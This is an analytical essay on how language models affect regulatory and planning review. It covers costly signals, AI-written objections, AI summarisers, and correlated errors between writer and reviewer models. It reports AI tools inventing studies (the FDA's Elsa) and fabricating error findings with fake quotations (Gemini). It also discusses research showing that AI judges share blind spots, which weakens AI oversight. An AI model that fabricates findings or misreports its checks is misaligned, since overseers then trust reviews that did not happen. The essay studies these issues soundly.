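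Regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch, so a study like this cannot fully separate the effect of surveillance from the reasons for it. California's workplace safety agency, however, randomly selected some businesses in hazardous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries was 26 per cent lower. Inspectors see unguarded saws as well as safety manuals, so the result is weak evidence of what the agency would have achieved by reading the manuals alone.

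Drug approval offers the best evidence on whether reading files catches problems, because reviewers decide mainly on documents and data, and harm to patients shows up later. Since 1992 US law has set target dates by which the FDA should finish its reviews. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals piled up just before these dates. The drugs approved in that rush later had more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market and severe warnings. This suggests that reading the files did catch problems, because otherwise hurrying the reviewers should have made no difference.

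Another possible explanation for the pattern is that reviewers leave the drugs they doubt most until the last moment, and those drugs would have caused more trouble under any schedule. FDA analysts also disputed an earlier version of the finding. And unlike most officials who read applications, FDA reviewers can reanalyse data on individual patients, which companies must send them. The result is therefore better evidence about reviews that include the underlying data than about reviews of a written summary.

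Carpenter and colleagues also studied the FDA's advisory committees and concluded that deadlines may do harm by cutting short the discussion at the end of a review. NuScale's boron problem came to a head at that stage, in the last six months of a review that lasted more than three and a half years. Faster drafting might help an agency catch more than it did before if the saved time gave its experts longer to argue at the end, but an agency that used all of that time to decide earlier could lose the stage at which NuScale added holes to the riser.

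## Whether the effort of writing told reviewers anything

Few reviewers have time to examine every claim in a file, so they choose where to look closely. One clue has been how much care the applicant seemed to take. Consistent figures and a clear account of the risks suggested that competent people had prepared the application, while sloppy work raised doubts about their competence even before a reviewer found a mistake that mattered.

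Economists would call a careful file a costly signal. Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if the course taught nothing useful for the job. Such a signal works when it is harder for the wrong sort of sender to produce than for the right sort. A serious applicant has already done the calculations and only has to write them up, while a careless one would have to do them first. If most careless applicants don't think that worth the trouble, a careful file is evidence of a serious applicant.

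In an invented example, 80 of 100 applicants are serious and 20 are careless. When people write their own files, 90 per cent of the serious applicants and 20 per cent of the careless ones produce a careful file. With language models, 90 per cent of the careless applicants do too.

| | Careful files, by hand | Poor files, by hand | Careful files, with models | Poor files, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
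| From serious applicants | 72 | 8 | 72 | 8 |
| From careless applicants | 4 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Share from serious applicants | 95% | 33% | 80% | 80% |

Before opening a file, a reviewer can be 80 per cent confident that the applicant is serious. A careful file written by hand raises that to about 95 per cent. Once every applicant has a language model, a careful file leaves the reviewer's confidence at 80 per cent.

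This makes faults harder to find. Before models, a reviewer with time to examine 24 files closely could pick the 24 poor ones and reach 16 of the 20 careless applicants. With models, any 24 files chosen by their appearance would include only about five careless applicants on average, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before. How much this weakens the check depends on whether careless applicants propose more unsound projects. They may not, since careful people sometimes design dangerous things and careless applicants may propose something as simple as a garden wall.

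### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

The clearest measurement of a signal losing its value comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. People post small jobs on the site, and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes the letter in one click.

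To measure the signal, they had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the freelancer had read the job post and tailored the letter to it. A letter nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no marks for tailoring. They measured effort separately, as the time between opening the job post and sending the application.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on their application letters wrote better-tailored ones, and they were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have relied on this. A letter one standard deviation above the average improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was equivalent to a price cut of $14.85. The letters no longer predicted how well the job would go.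 The time a freelancer spent on the application still did, but employers could no longer judge it from the letter.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The employers lost almost nothing, because they paid less for the weaker freelancers. A permitting agency that approves a careless applicant gets no such discount, and the neighbours or patients bear the harm.

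The analogy has limits. These letters averaged 89 words and took about a minute and a half, while much of the effort in a reactor application goes into calculations that a drafting tool doesn't replace. Employers had little else to go on, since a freelancer's ratings and history revealed very little about ability. Regulators often know an applicant's compliance record, which Short and Toffel found helped predict whether industrial plants kept their promises. The 19 and 14 per cent figures come from a model in which letters lose all their value as a signal, whereas the real letters kept some of it. The findings probably apply best to documents that are mostly prose, such as the planning statement for a loft conversion.

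Losing a signal can also help people who write badly. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website and found that its writing tool raised the chance of a reply from employers and improved the weakest writers' letters most. A builder with sound plans and poor English would benefit in the same way. Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, adds that under some conditions AI reveals skill more clearly. For example, an engineer who knows a plant well might get a much better safety analysis from a model than one who doesn't.

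### When hassle keeps out the wrong people

Some economists have defended tiresome procedures as a way to discourage the wrong applicants. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, considered a government that wants to help people in need but can't observe need directly. It could require applicants to go through an ordeal, a burden that benefits nobody in itself. If a payment is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another, an ordeal that takes away 11 units will deter the second person and leave the first 89 units better off. They suggested that the tedious paperwork of many welfare programmes might do this. But they concluded that such restrictions work only if they burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for.

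Permits often fail that condition, because an ordeal selects the applicants who want the permit most, and their projects aren't necessarily safe. If filing costs £15,000, a family that would gain £10,000 from a sound room over its garage will give up, while a developer who stands to make £500,000 from flats on a flood plain will pay. Paperwork favours sound projects when it is harder to complete for unsound ones, as a flood calculation is for a site that floods.

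The best evidence on what hassle does in practice comes from US disability benefits. The Social Security Administration's local offices help people file claims but don't decide them, so closing an office makes applying harder but leaves the medical standard unchanged. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. The closures cut applications by 10 per cent and the number of recipients by 16 per cent. If hassle had mainly put off people with weak claims, the number of recipients should have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications.

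The figures behind those percentages show that the screen worked badly. In each zip code, a closure meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals a quarter. If all the missing approvals belonged to people who no longer applied, nearly four in five of those put off would have qualified, compared with about half of all applicants. Some people may instead have applied without help and been rejected because their claims were badly prepared, which would be little better.

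The closures discouraged people with little education and low earnings the most. In an earlier summary of the research, Deshpande and Li (2017) reported that better-off applicants hurried to file before their office closed, or applied online afterwards, while poorer ones did neither. The added burden looks small to an outsider, since the average wait at the remaining offices rose by less than five minutes and the drive to the nearest one by about ten.

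Hassle sometimes works as Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which making households apply in person for a welfare programme screened out richer ones, and another in the United States in which help with food aid applications brought in healthier people who were due smaller benefits. They also show that, in theory, hassle has the opposite effect if applying mainly takes mental effort rather than time. An hour in a queue costs a well-paid person more, but a complicated form is harder for someone who left school early.

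Writing a file is mostly a cost of that second type, which is the type language models reduce. Richer applicants could already avoid it by hiring a consultant. A careful file might therefore have shown that an applicant was serious or only that they had money, and a reviewer would have found it hard to tell which. That weakens the case for regretting the loss of the old signal, at least for small projects.

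The evidence from disability benefits weakens the case for burdensome applications less where a wrong approval would do great harm. Deshpande and Li estimated that closing Social Security field offices cost society 5.4 times what it saved, using the government's own standard of who deserves disability benefits. Under the strictest standard, which counts only the most severely disabled as deserving, the closures did more good than harm. An agency that licenses reactors has a similar reason to accept losing some sound applicants, provided that the hassle also stops unsound ones.

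### Objections for £45

In English planning, both applicants and the public can now write submissions with little effort. Councils invite neighbours to comment on planning applications because residents may know things about a site that the developer and the officer don't. A letter of objection used to take an evening to write, so the officer could also infer that the resident cared enough to spend that time.

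Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a website called Objector that analyses a planning application and ranks a user's possible objections by impact. If it finds valid grounds, the user can pay £45 for a set of letters, reports, video and speeches. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* reports that a rival service sells generated letters for £99.

One AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester, according to Peters's *Drowning in AI tide*. In the Midlands, one resident sent the council more than 500 emails, all apparently machine-written, about a plan for new homes. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* reports that they included a 160-page report, full of errors and irrelevant material, on the developer's 35-page transport statement.

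Another objector, who opposed a plan for 160 homes, sent the council an entire ChatGPT conversation by mistake. The model had first drafted a letter from the resident's concerns. The resident then asked whether it could add anything else, and it suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the combined effect of several developments, none of which the resident had mentioned. The officer could not have told from the finished letter alone which concerns were the resident's.

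Looking like a lot of work now sometimes counts against a document. In a planning appeal in Wiltshire, an objector who apparently had no planning qualifications submitted a long statement with extensive citations. The inspector might have been impressed by it a few years ago, but wrote that it would have been "a significant undertaking even for the most experienced planning consultant" and suspected undeclared use of AI.

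When writing takes little effort, it is also easy to invent the writers. Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* that the head of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven in the names of made-up neighbours. The penalty was a conditional discharge and a little over £100.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in a national consultation on vaping in October 2023. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper account of a University of Edinburgh study, which found that the health department had identified 76 per cent of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6 per cent of the valid responses supported the government's plans. If officials had counted every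 response, support would have appeared to be about 19 per cent. The bots mostly answered multiple-choice questions, for which a language model is hardly needed, but a model could also have written a different letter for each bot.

In principle, none of this should change a planning decision. Longwall points out that officers give an issue the same consideration whether one person raises it or dozens do. But officers still have to read and record every letter, and having many generated ones makes it harder to see what residents are worried about. Elected councillors may also pay more attention to the number of letters than officers do.

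### What residents gain

The effort of writing an objection was also a poor test of whether someone had a good reason to object. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) cites a study of 115 Californian cities, which found that people who speak at public hearings are older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than their communities as a whole. A resident who rents, works in the evening and has never read a planning policy may have as good a reason to object as a retired solicitor, but used to be much less likely to do so.

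Objector's co-founder Hannah George told The Negotiator that the service "levels the playing field" for people who can't afford a planning consultant. George has a commercial interest in saying this, but Amerdeep Clarke, the Local Government Ombudsman, who hears complaints against councils, made a similar point to Peters. Clarke said that AI used well could help people who struggle to put their concerns into words, but that it was also making a growing number of complaints more complex than necessary.

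Residents may gain most from using models to read. A model can explain a transport assessment to somebody who has lived beside the junction for thirty years and knows when lorries block it. If that person writes two plain paragraphs about the lorries, the council learns something it could not have got from the developer. It would learn much less from eight more pages on heritage written by the model.

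### Putting a cost back

Some responses try to make people think before they submit. The mildest comes from the Planning Advisory Service (PAS), which supports English councils. Its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* responds to councils' reports of overlong comments containing invented policy or case law. It asks AI platforms to have their models cite only real policies, say when they can't confirm one, leave out irrelevant matters such as house prices, and normally keep objections to 800 to 1,000 words. Models should also prompt users to delete anything they don't understand, which would catch some of the objections that nobody held until a model suggested them. But PAS can only encourage AI companies to follow this advice, and a model can produce a short letter as easily as a long one.

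Since September 2024, the Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals, has asked people to declare their use of AI. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, notes that the Inspectorate updated the rule in February 2026. The first version asked people to label every passage that AI had created or altered and to give the date of use. A reader's comment under Longwall's article called such labelling impractical, because people draft with AI over many sessions. The current version, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, requires only a short statement saying what the person used AI for, what checks they made, and that they take responsibility for the content. People don't have to declare spelling and grammar tools.

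Writing the statement takes a minute, so it does not restore the effort that a careful document used to require, but it does create a possible penalty for a bad one. The Inspectorate warns that improper use of AI could count as unreasonable behaviour, for which an inspector can order one party to pay another's costs. For major infrastructure projects, TLT's *Infrastructure planning blog 41* reports that the examiners can reject a submission that does not declare its use of AI. These penalties should worry a professional planning agent more than a neighbour, and they apply only if somebody notices the improper or undeclared use.

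There is little evidence so far on how many people comply with the rule. In October 2024 the Planning Inspectorate said it had recorded no declared uses of AI in applications for consent to construct works since January (*FOI 2024046 use of AI in applications*, 2024). The rule was only a few weeks old, so the answer is almost no evidence of how much AI was actually used.

An honest declaration of AI use helps a reader judge effort only if the reader may take it into account. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. Some planning authorities don't let reviewers weigh declarations this way. In Scotland, Highland Council's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, asks applicants to declare AI use but gives an application no more or less weight because of it. That is fair to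 a builder with poor English, but it means the declaration can't restore good writing as a sign of effort.

Deborah Evans, who heads the association of council lawyers, told Peters that councils are also considering fixed word limits and asking residents to explain their concerns aloud. A word limit mainly saves the officer's time. Speaking does bring back some of the effort, because a person has to understand an objection to explain it and answer a question about it. But it is hardest for people who are shy, disabled or at work when the office is open, so it may repeat what happened when the Social Security offices closed.

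In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, announced a cap of six grant applications a year from any one lead researcher, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Each application now uses up one of six chances, so a researcher with 40 generated proposals has to choose, and probably submits the ones they believe in. Reviewers can therefore learn something from the fact that a proposal was submitted. The cap doesn't make the application form longer, and most researchers never come near the limit.

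Caps suit agencies that deal repeatedly with applicants they can identify. They would do little for building permits, where a family may apply once in twenty years, or for reactors. A limit of one comment per person on each planning application would have stopped the resident with 500 emails, but without identity checks it would not have stopped comments in the names of the nightclub's invented neighbours.

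### Letting a machine read the letters

Other responses leave writing easy and make reading easier too. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI, a language model tool for consultations on local plans and other policy documents. It splits each response into comments and matches them to the policies they concern, such as affordable housing or climate change. It summarises all the comments on each policy, chapter or site, and can map where they came from. PlanAI is separate from PlanAssist, which helps officers decide householder applications.

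In its first trial, PlanAI summarised 320 responses in 16 minutes, a job that had taken planners about 18.5 hours. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* reports that the project team noticed no differences in quality between these summaries and the planners' own. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the team was judging its own tool and gave no count of errors or omissions.

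The tool also saves less time than it appears to. Planners spent more than 60 hours logging and summarising the 320 responses. Alexander Lord, one of the developers, said that planners would still read every submission when they responded to it. If they do, the tool saves at most the time they spent writing summaries, which was less than a third of the total.

Five more authorities then tried PlanAI and reported time savings of around 90 per cent. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) also describes problems. Greenwich had 3,000 comments from 600 people and found that the tool had matched some comments to the wrong policies. Some early reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from issues raised by few. Preparing the responses and rerunning the tool took some authorities two to three weeks. The ministry's account does not give an error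 rate either, so nobody outside the project can tell how often a comment goes missing.

Greater Cambridge has added two safeguards. It lets respondents opt out of AI summaries, and about 5 per cent did so in its latest local plan consultation. It also shows people a summary of their comment as they submit it and lets them correct it, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). If a farmer wrote about lorries and an old mine shaft but the summary mentioned only lorries, the farmer could add the shaft. This is a better check than an officer's second look, because the farmer knows what the comment was meant to say. To guard against similar omissions in appeals, the Inspectorate requires councils to send it the original comments as well as any AI summary.

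Using AI to summarise objections does nothing to discourage people from using it to write them. If a council can summarise 1,588 objections in a few minutes, a campaign has no reason to stop at that number, and even an accurate summary would describe concerns that a model had suggested. Sarbjit Bakhshi of the London Office of Technology and Innovation told Peters that councils' costs need not rise if they use AI agents themselves. He may be right about costs, but using agents does not help an officer work out which concerns residents actually have.

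Longwall suggests asking people structured questions about matters such as traffic, and polling a representative sample of local residents, rather than relying on whoever chooses to write. Sanchez similarly points out that in American local referendums, officials verify each voter and nobody can produce 20,000 votes overnight. Either method would show a council what most residents want much better than a count of letters would. A poll would probably miss the one farmer who knows about the mine shaft, so councils would still need to accept letters.

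## Whether a machine reader finds a machine writer's errors

If a council's software overlooks one letter among 1,588, the officer probably loses nothing, because other residents will have made the same point. But a drug company's file may contain a wrong dose in only one place, and if the agency's reader overlooks it, nobody else is likely to raise it. For files like these, the critics' case depends on their claim that the agency's model tends to miss errors made by the applicant's model.

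A second reader helps only if its mistakes differ from the writer's. If a writer and a proofreader both think "accommodate" has one m, the proofreader won't correct the misspelling.

### One error in each of 100 files

Suppose an agency receives 100 files, each with one serious error. Its reader misses 20 per cent of serious errors on average, so we would expect 20 faulty files to get through. But if a model wrote the files, it probably also checked them and corrected the errors it could find, so the 100 that remain are ones it overlooked. If the agency's reader tends to overlook the same errors, it might let 60 of the files through, even though its average over all serious errors is still 20 per cent.

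Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that fits this case. If two readers miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of errors that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when one reader's misses give no hint about the other's, and 1 when both always miss the same errors.

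Suppose the writer's drafts began with 500 serious errors, and the writer's own check and the agency's reader each miss 20 per cent. The writer's check leaves 100. If their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 4 per cent of the 500, which gives the 20 files. With a correlation of 0.5, the second part of the formula adds 8 percentage points, so both miss 12 per cent, which gives the 60.

An agency can't tell from vendors' accuracy figures for each tool whether a machine reader will find a machine writer's errors. When one reader misses 10 per cent of errors and another misses 5 per cent, 0.5 per cent will get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 5 per cent will if the weaker reader misses everything the better one does.

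### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

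Kim and colleagues then graded other models against one model's answers. Wrong answers counted as right whenever the reference model had made the same mistake, so this method overrated models less accurate than the reference model, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

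Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers from other models, using only their own knowledge. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 per cent to 41. Research in 2024 had found that models favour their own text. These results suggest that they also favour text from models that resemble them, so an agency may not avoid the problem by using a model from a different company than its applicants do.

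The trend seems to have continued with newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right 66 per cent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The errors of leading models and small ones were almost uncorrelated, at 0.07.

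Putting these figures into the formula gives a rough idea of what a second judge adds. The table shows the results for 100 pairs of answers, with a coin toss for comparison.

| First judge | Second judge | First judge's errors | Errors the second catches | Errors both make | Right answers the second disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Small model | 34 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Leading model | Leading model | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
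| Leading model | Small model | 8 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Leading model | Coin toss | 8 | 4 | 4 | 46 |

A second leading model misses about 60 per cent of the first one's errors, the same figure as in the invented example. A coin toss would catch more of them, about half, but it would also dispute half of the right answers. The small model is hardly better than the coin, so a reader that differs from the writer is of little use unless it is also competent.

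The table also shows that two small models are both wrong in 16 cases out of 100, and two leading models in five, because leading models make far fewer errors. Better models may therefore let fewer faults through overall, even though their errors are more correlated and a second model adds less to the first.

Some of the correlation may also come from the answer key. If the key is wrong on three pairs in 100, three excellent judges will all be marked wrong on those pairs, which would account for more than half of the five shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed their result for small models. But small models make so many errors that a few bad labels hardly matter, so this doesn't settle the question for the leading models. The study did not identify what causes the correlation.

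Choosing a reader from a different family of models than the writer seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

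They also propose a check that needs no answer key, which is to ask the reader separately about a claim and its opposite. A reader that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more must be wrong once. An agency could run this check on a leakage limit without knowing the limit. The check can't detect a reader that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and readers trained to be consistent tend to fail in this way.

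### Adding more readers

Adding more models to a review panel does little to help an agency outvote the errors they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimated that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges, and it did no better than its best member.

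The same happened with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote discards the right answer when too few models choose it. It would be better for an agency to have a person check every fault that any reader flags, if there is time to deal with the false alarms.

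Multiple-choice tests may understate the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong, but it did find such questions in open-ended mathematics and programming. Reviewing a file is also an open-ended task.

### A model reviewing another model's work

None of these studies had one model write a document and another look for faults in it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model, in a fresh session, and models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed them.

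Two reviews by the writer's own model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The gain might have come from using a different model or simply from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper Google model was no better than the writer's own.

This is some evidence that an agency should not read files with the same model that wrote them. But the experiment doesn't measure how well a model finds the writer's own mistakes, because somebody planted the errors afterwards. A model may easily spot a fault it would never have made, and the errors that matter most here are those it would make again.

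### What machines find that people miss

Shared blind spots have to be weighed against the many errors that people miss. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents and tested both models and people. On errors that required reasoning, such as a growth figure in the text that contradicted a table, people found 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o found 57 per cent. However, 72 per cent of GPT-4o's flags were wrong, against 15 per cent of the people's, partly because a flag counted as right only if it named the correct type of error. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are now mainly useful as a lower bound for what machines can do.

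A later model raised far fewer false alarms. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published, peer-reviewed AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. Human experts examined 316 of these and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. Most of the mistakes were minor, and peer reviewers don't usually check every equation, but an official with forty files to read probably doesn't either.

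Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in their own papers to estimate how many the tool missed. It found 60 per cent of them, including 67 per cent of the errors in mathematics but only 54 per cent of the wrong cross-references. An ordinary program that looks up each section number would do better on cross-references, and agencies don't need a language model for that job or for adding up a column.

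The most recent test used harder errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting something important. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for 30 cents a paper. A commercial review tool caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so pooling their findings helped much more than voting does.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would have asked whether they had tried many measures and published only the ones that worked. Omissions also matter in permits, where an application may lack a bat survey or fail to mention a temporary track across a wetland.

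GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, and some probably pointed to real faults in the original papers. Anyone using such a tool would have to go through about 50 comments per document.

Experienced reviewers also raise points that machines don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a study, involving 45 scientists, of reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. It found that 94 per cent of GPT-5.4's points were sound, but that the model raised only 27 per cent of the points on the human experts' list. Claude Opus models raised 38 or 39 per cent but made more mistakes. Models have improved since these tests. In Litvak's, GPT-5.5 found 66 errors without extended reasoning, while its predecessor had found 60 three months earlier. But models are still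 much better at checking what is on the page than at thinking of what should be there.

### Why real errors are harder than planted ones

Planted errors probably make machine readers look better than they are. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier tests. In one, experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents, and the best model found 64 per cent. The other used 83 published papers with genuine errors that had led to a correction or retraction, and no model found more than about 21 per cent of the errors. Both tests used 2025 models, so newer ones should do better on each, but the gap between the two results is likely to remain.

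An inserted error usually contradicts the text around it because whoever inserted it changed only one sentence. People who make a real mistake tend to write the rest of the document to fit it, and a model that drafts a whole file could do this even more thoroughly. When the Idaho laboratory's tool wrote a leakage limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500, a reader looking for inconsistencies would have caught the error if the right figure appeared elsewhere in the file. If the tool had written 10,500 in all twelve places where the limit appears, the file would have been consistent. Finding the mistake would then have required the original design documents, but even a simple program could have done it with them.

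Models also do worse as the amount of text grows. A study by He and colleagues found that a combined score for accuracy and completeness fell from 40 to 17 per cent as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,000 words. Parekh and colleagues planted three errors in each of 60 academic papers, including absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir", and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. With one paper or a small batch, it found 50 to 60 per cent. When they gave it 48 papers in batches of eight, it found 4 of 144 errors, or 2.8 per cent. It also reported errors that did not exist, with page numbers and quotations, and some were in the same style as the planted phrases, such as a "telepathic squirrel".

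The test was one run with one model, which had to fetch the papers from web links and may not have been able to open some of them. The collapse shows that a failed review can look just like a successful one, but not that models can't read long files. Software could have rejected every invented finding by searching the papers for the words the model claimed to quote.

Splitting a file into small parts avoids overloading the model but makes it harder to compare the parts. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (2026) tested models on building drawings and specifications, giving them either whole pages or close-ups of small areas. When a drawing citation was wrong, the models reached the right verdict in 18 of 20 trials with close-ups and nine of 20 with whole pages. However, only seven of the close-up reports identified the actual fault. When separate documents conflicted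 about doors and glazing, the models reached the right verdict in seven of 20 trials with whole pages and only one of 20 with close-ups. Boeing's two figures for how far MCAS could move the tail were also in separate documents.

Machines already do some things better than tired people when reading thousands of pages, especially if ordinary software checks the references and sums. The critics are most likely to be right about files that repeat the same error throughout or leave something out.

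### Drug companies' drafts and the FDA's reader

In drug approval, companies and regulators already use language models on real files. After a trial, a company writes a clinical study report, which describes how the trial ran, how patients responded and what side effects they had. Anthropic says that Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, uses Anthropic's Claude model to produce a first draft in about ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. Anthropic sells Claude, and its claim leaves out the time people spend checking the draft.

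There is better evidence on applications to begin human trials. In the 2025 study of commercial drafting software for these applications, the software cut drafting time by about 97 per cent. An assessor who did not know which drafts came from the software gave the software's two drafts quality scores of about 70 and 78 per cent. The assessor found no critical regulatory errors, but found weaknesses in emphasis, conciseness and clarity. Poor emphasis can affect a review, because a hurried reviewer may never get to a liver problem that a summary mentions only in its fortieth paragraph.

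The FDA launched Elsa, an AI tool, in June 2025. It said Elsa would help staff summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. It also said Elsa did not learn from the data companies submitted. A month earlier, the agency had quoted one of its scientists saying that a pilot version did in minutes what used to take three days.

Within days of the launch, some staff told NBC News that Elsa had given wrong or partly wrong answers to questions about approved products. In July 2025 CNN reported, citing three employees and internal documents, that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Employees also said it could not open many of the documents they needed, including companies' submissions. One said anything they did not have time to double-check was unreliable.

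Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI at the time, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could invent things. The health department said that CNN had mischaracterised the information. In December 2025 the FDA said that more than 70 per cent of its staff had used Elsa. Version 4.0 came out in May 2026.

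The staff's testimony is good evidence that Elsa invented studies, but it can't show how often. The officials talked about speed and how many people use the tool, but gave no error rate. The complaints are weak evidence of how Elsa performs now, because they concern the first version and version 4.0 presumably fixed some of its faults. The FDA could measure Elsa's current performance by planting errors in old applications and counting how many it finds, as Litvak did with psychology papers.

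A machine reader should be compared with the staff the FDA has now. According to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026), the agency is still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. If nobody has time to read an appendix closely, a machine that finds half the errors in it is an improvement, as long as the agency does not then treat the appendix as checked.

Invented references are among the easier machine errors to catch. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist, and the government issued a corrected version. A program can look up every reference in a database in seconds, and a database doesn't share a language model's weaknesses. But the lookup doesn't show whether a real study supports the claim that cites it. Someone has to open the study to check that, and a second model working from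 memory might make the same mistake as the first.

Staff told reporters in 2025 that Elsa ran on a version of Claude, the same family of models that Novo Nordisk uses. The agency may have changed the model since. If it hasn't, closely related models write and read some of the files, and one would expect such models to share the most errors.

Drug reviewers have some protection that planning officers lack, because they can check the data on individual patients. Suppose a study report says that 14 patients had signs of liver damage, but the data show 17. A statistical program that recounts the patients will find the difference whoever wrote the report. Now suppose the report gives the right number and explains that three of the patients had liver disease before the trial. One model may accept this reasonable-sounding explanation from another, but a doctor might ask why the trial enrolled people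 with liver disease at all. Applicants may also learn which explanations the machine reader accepts and use those.

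## Whether an official's signature is still a check

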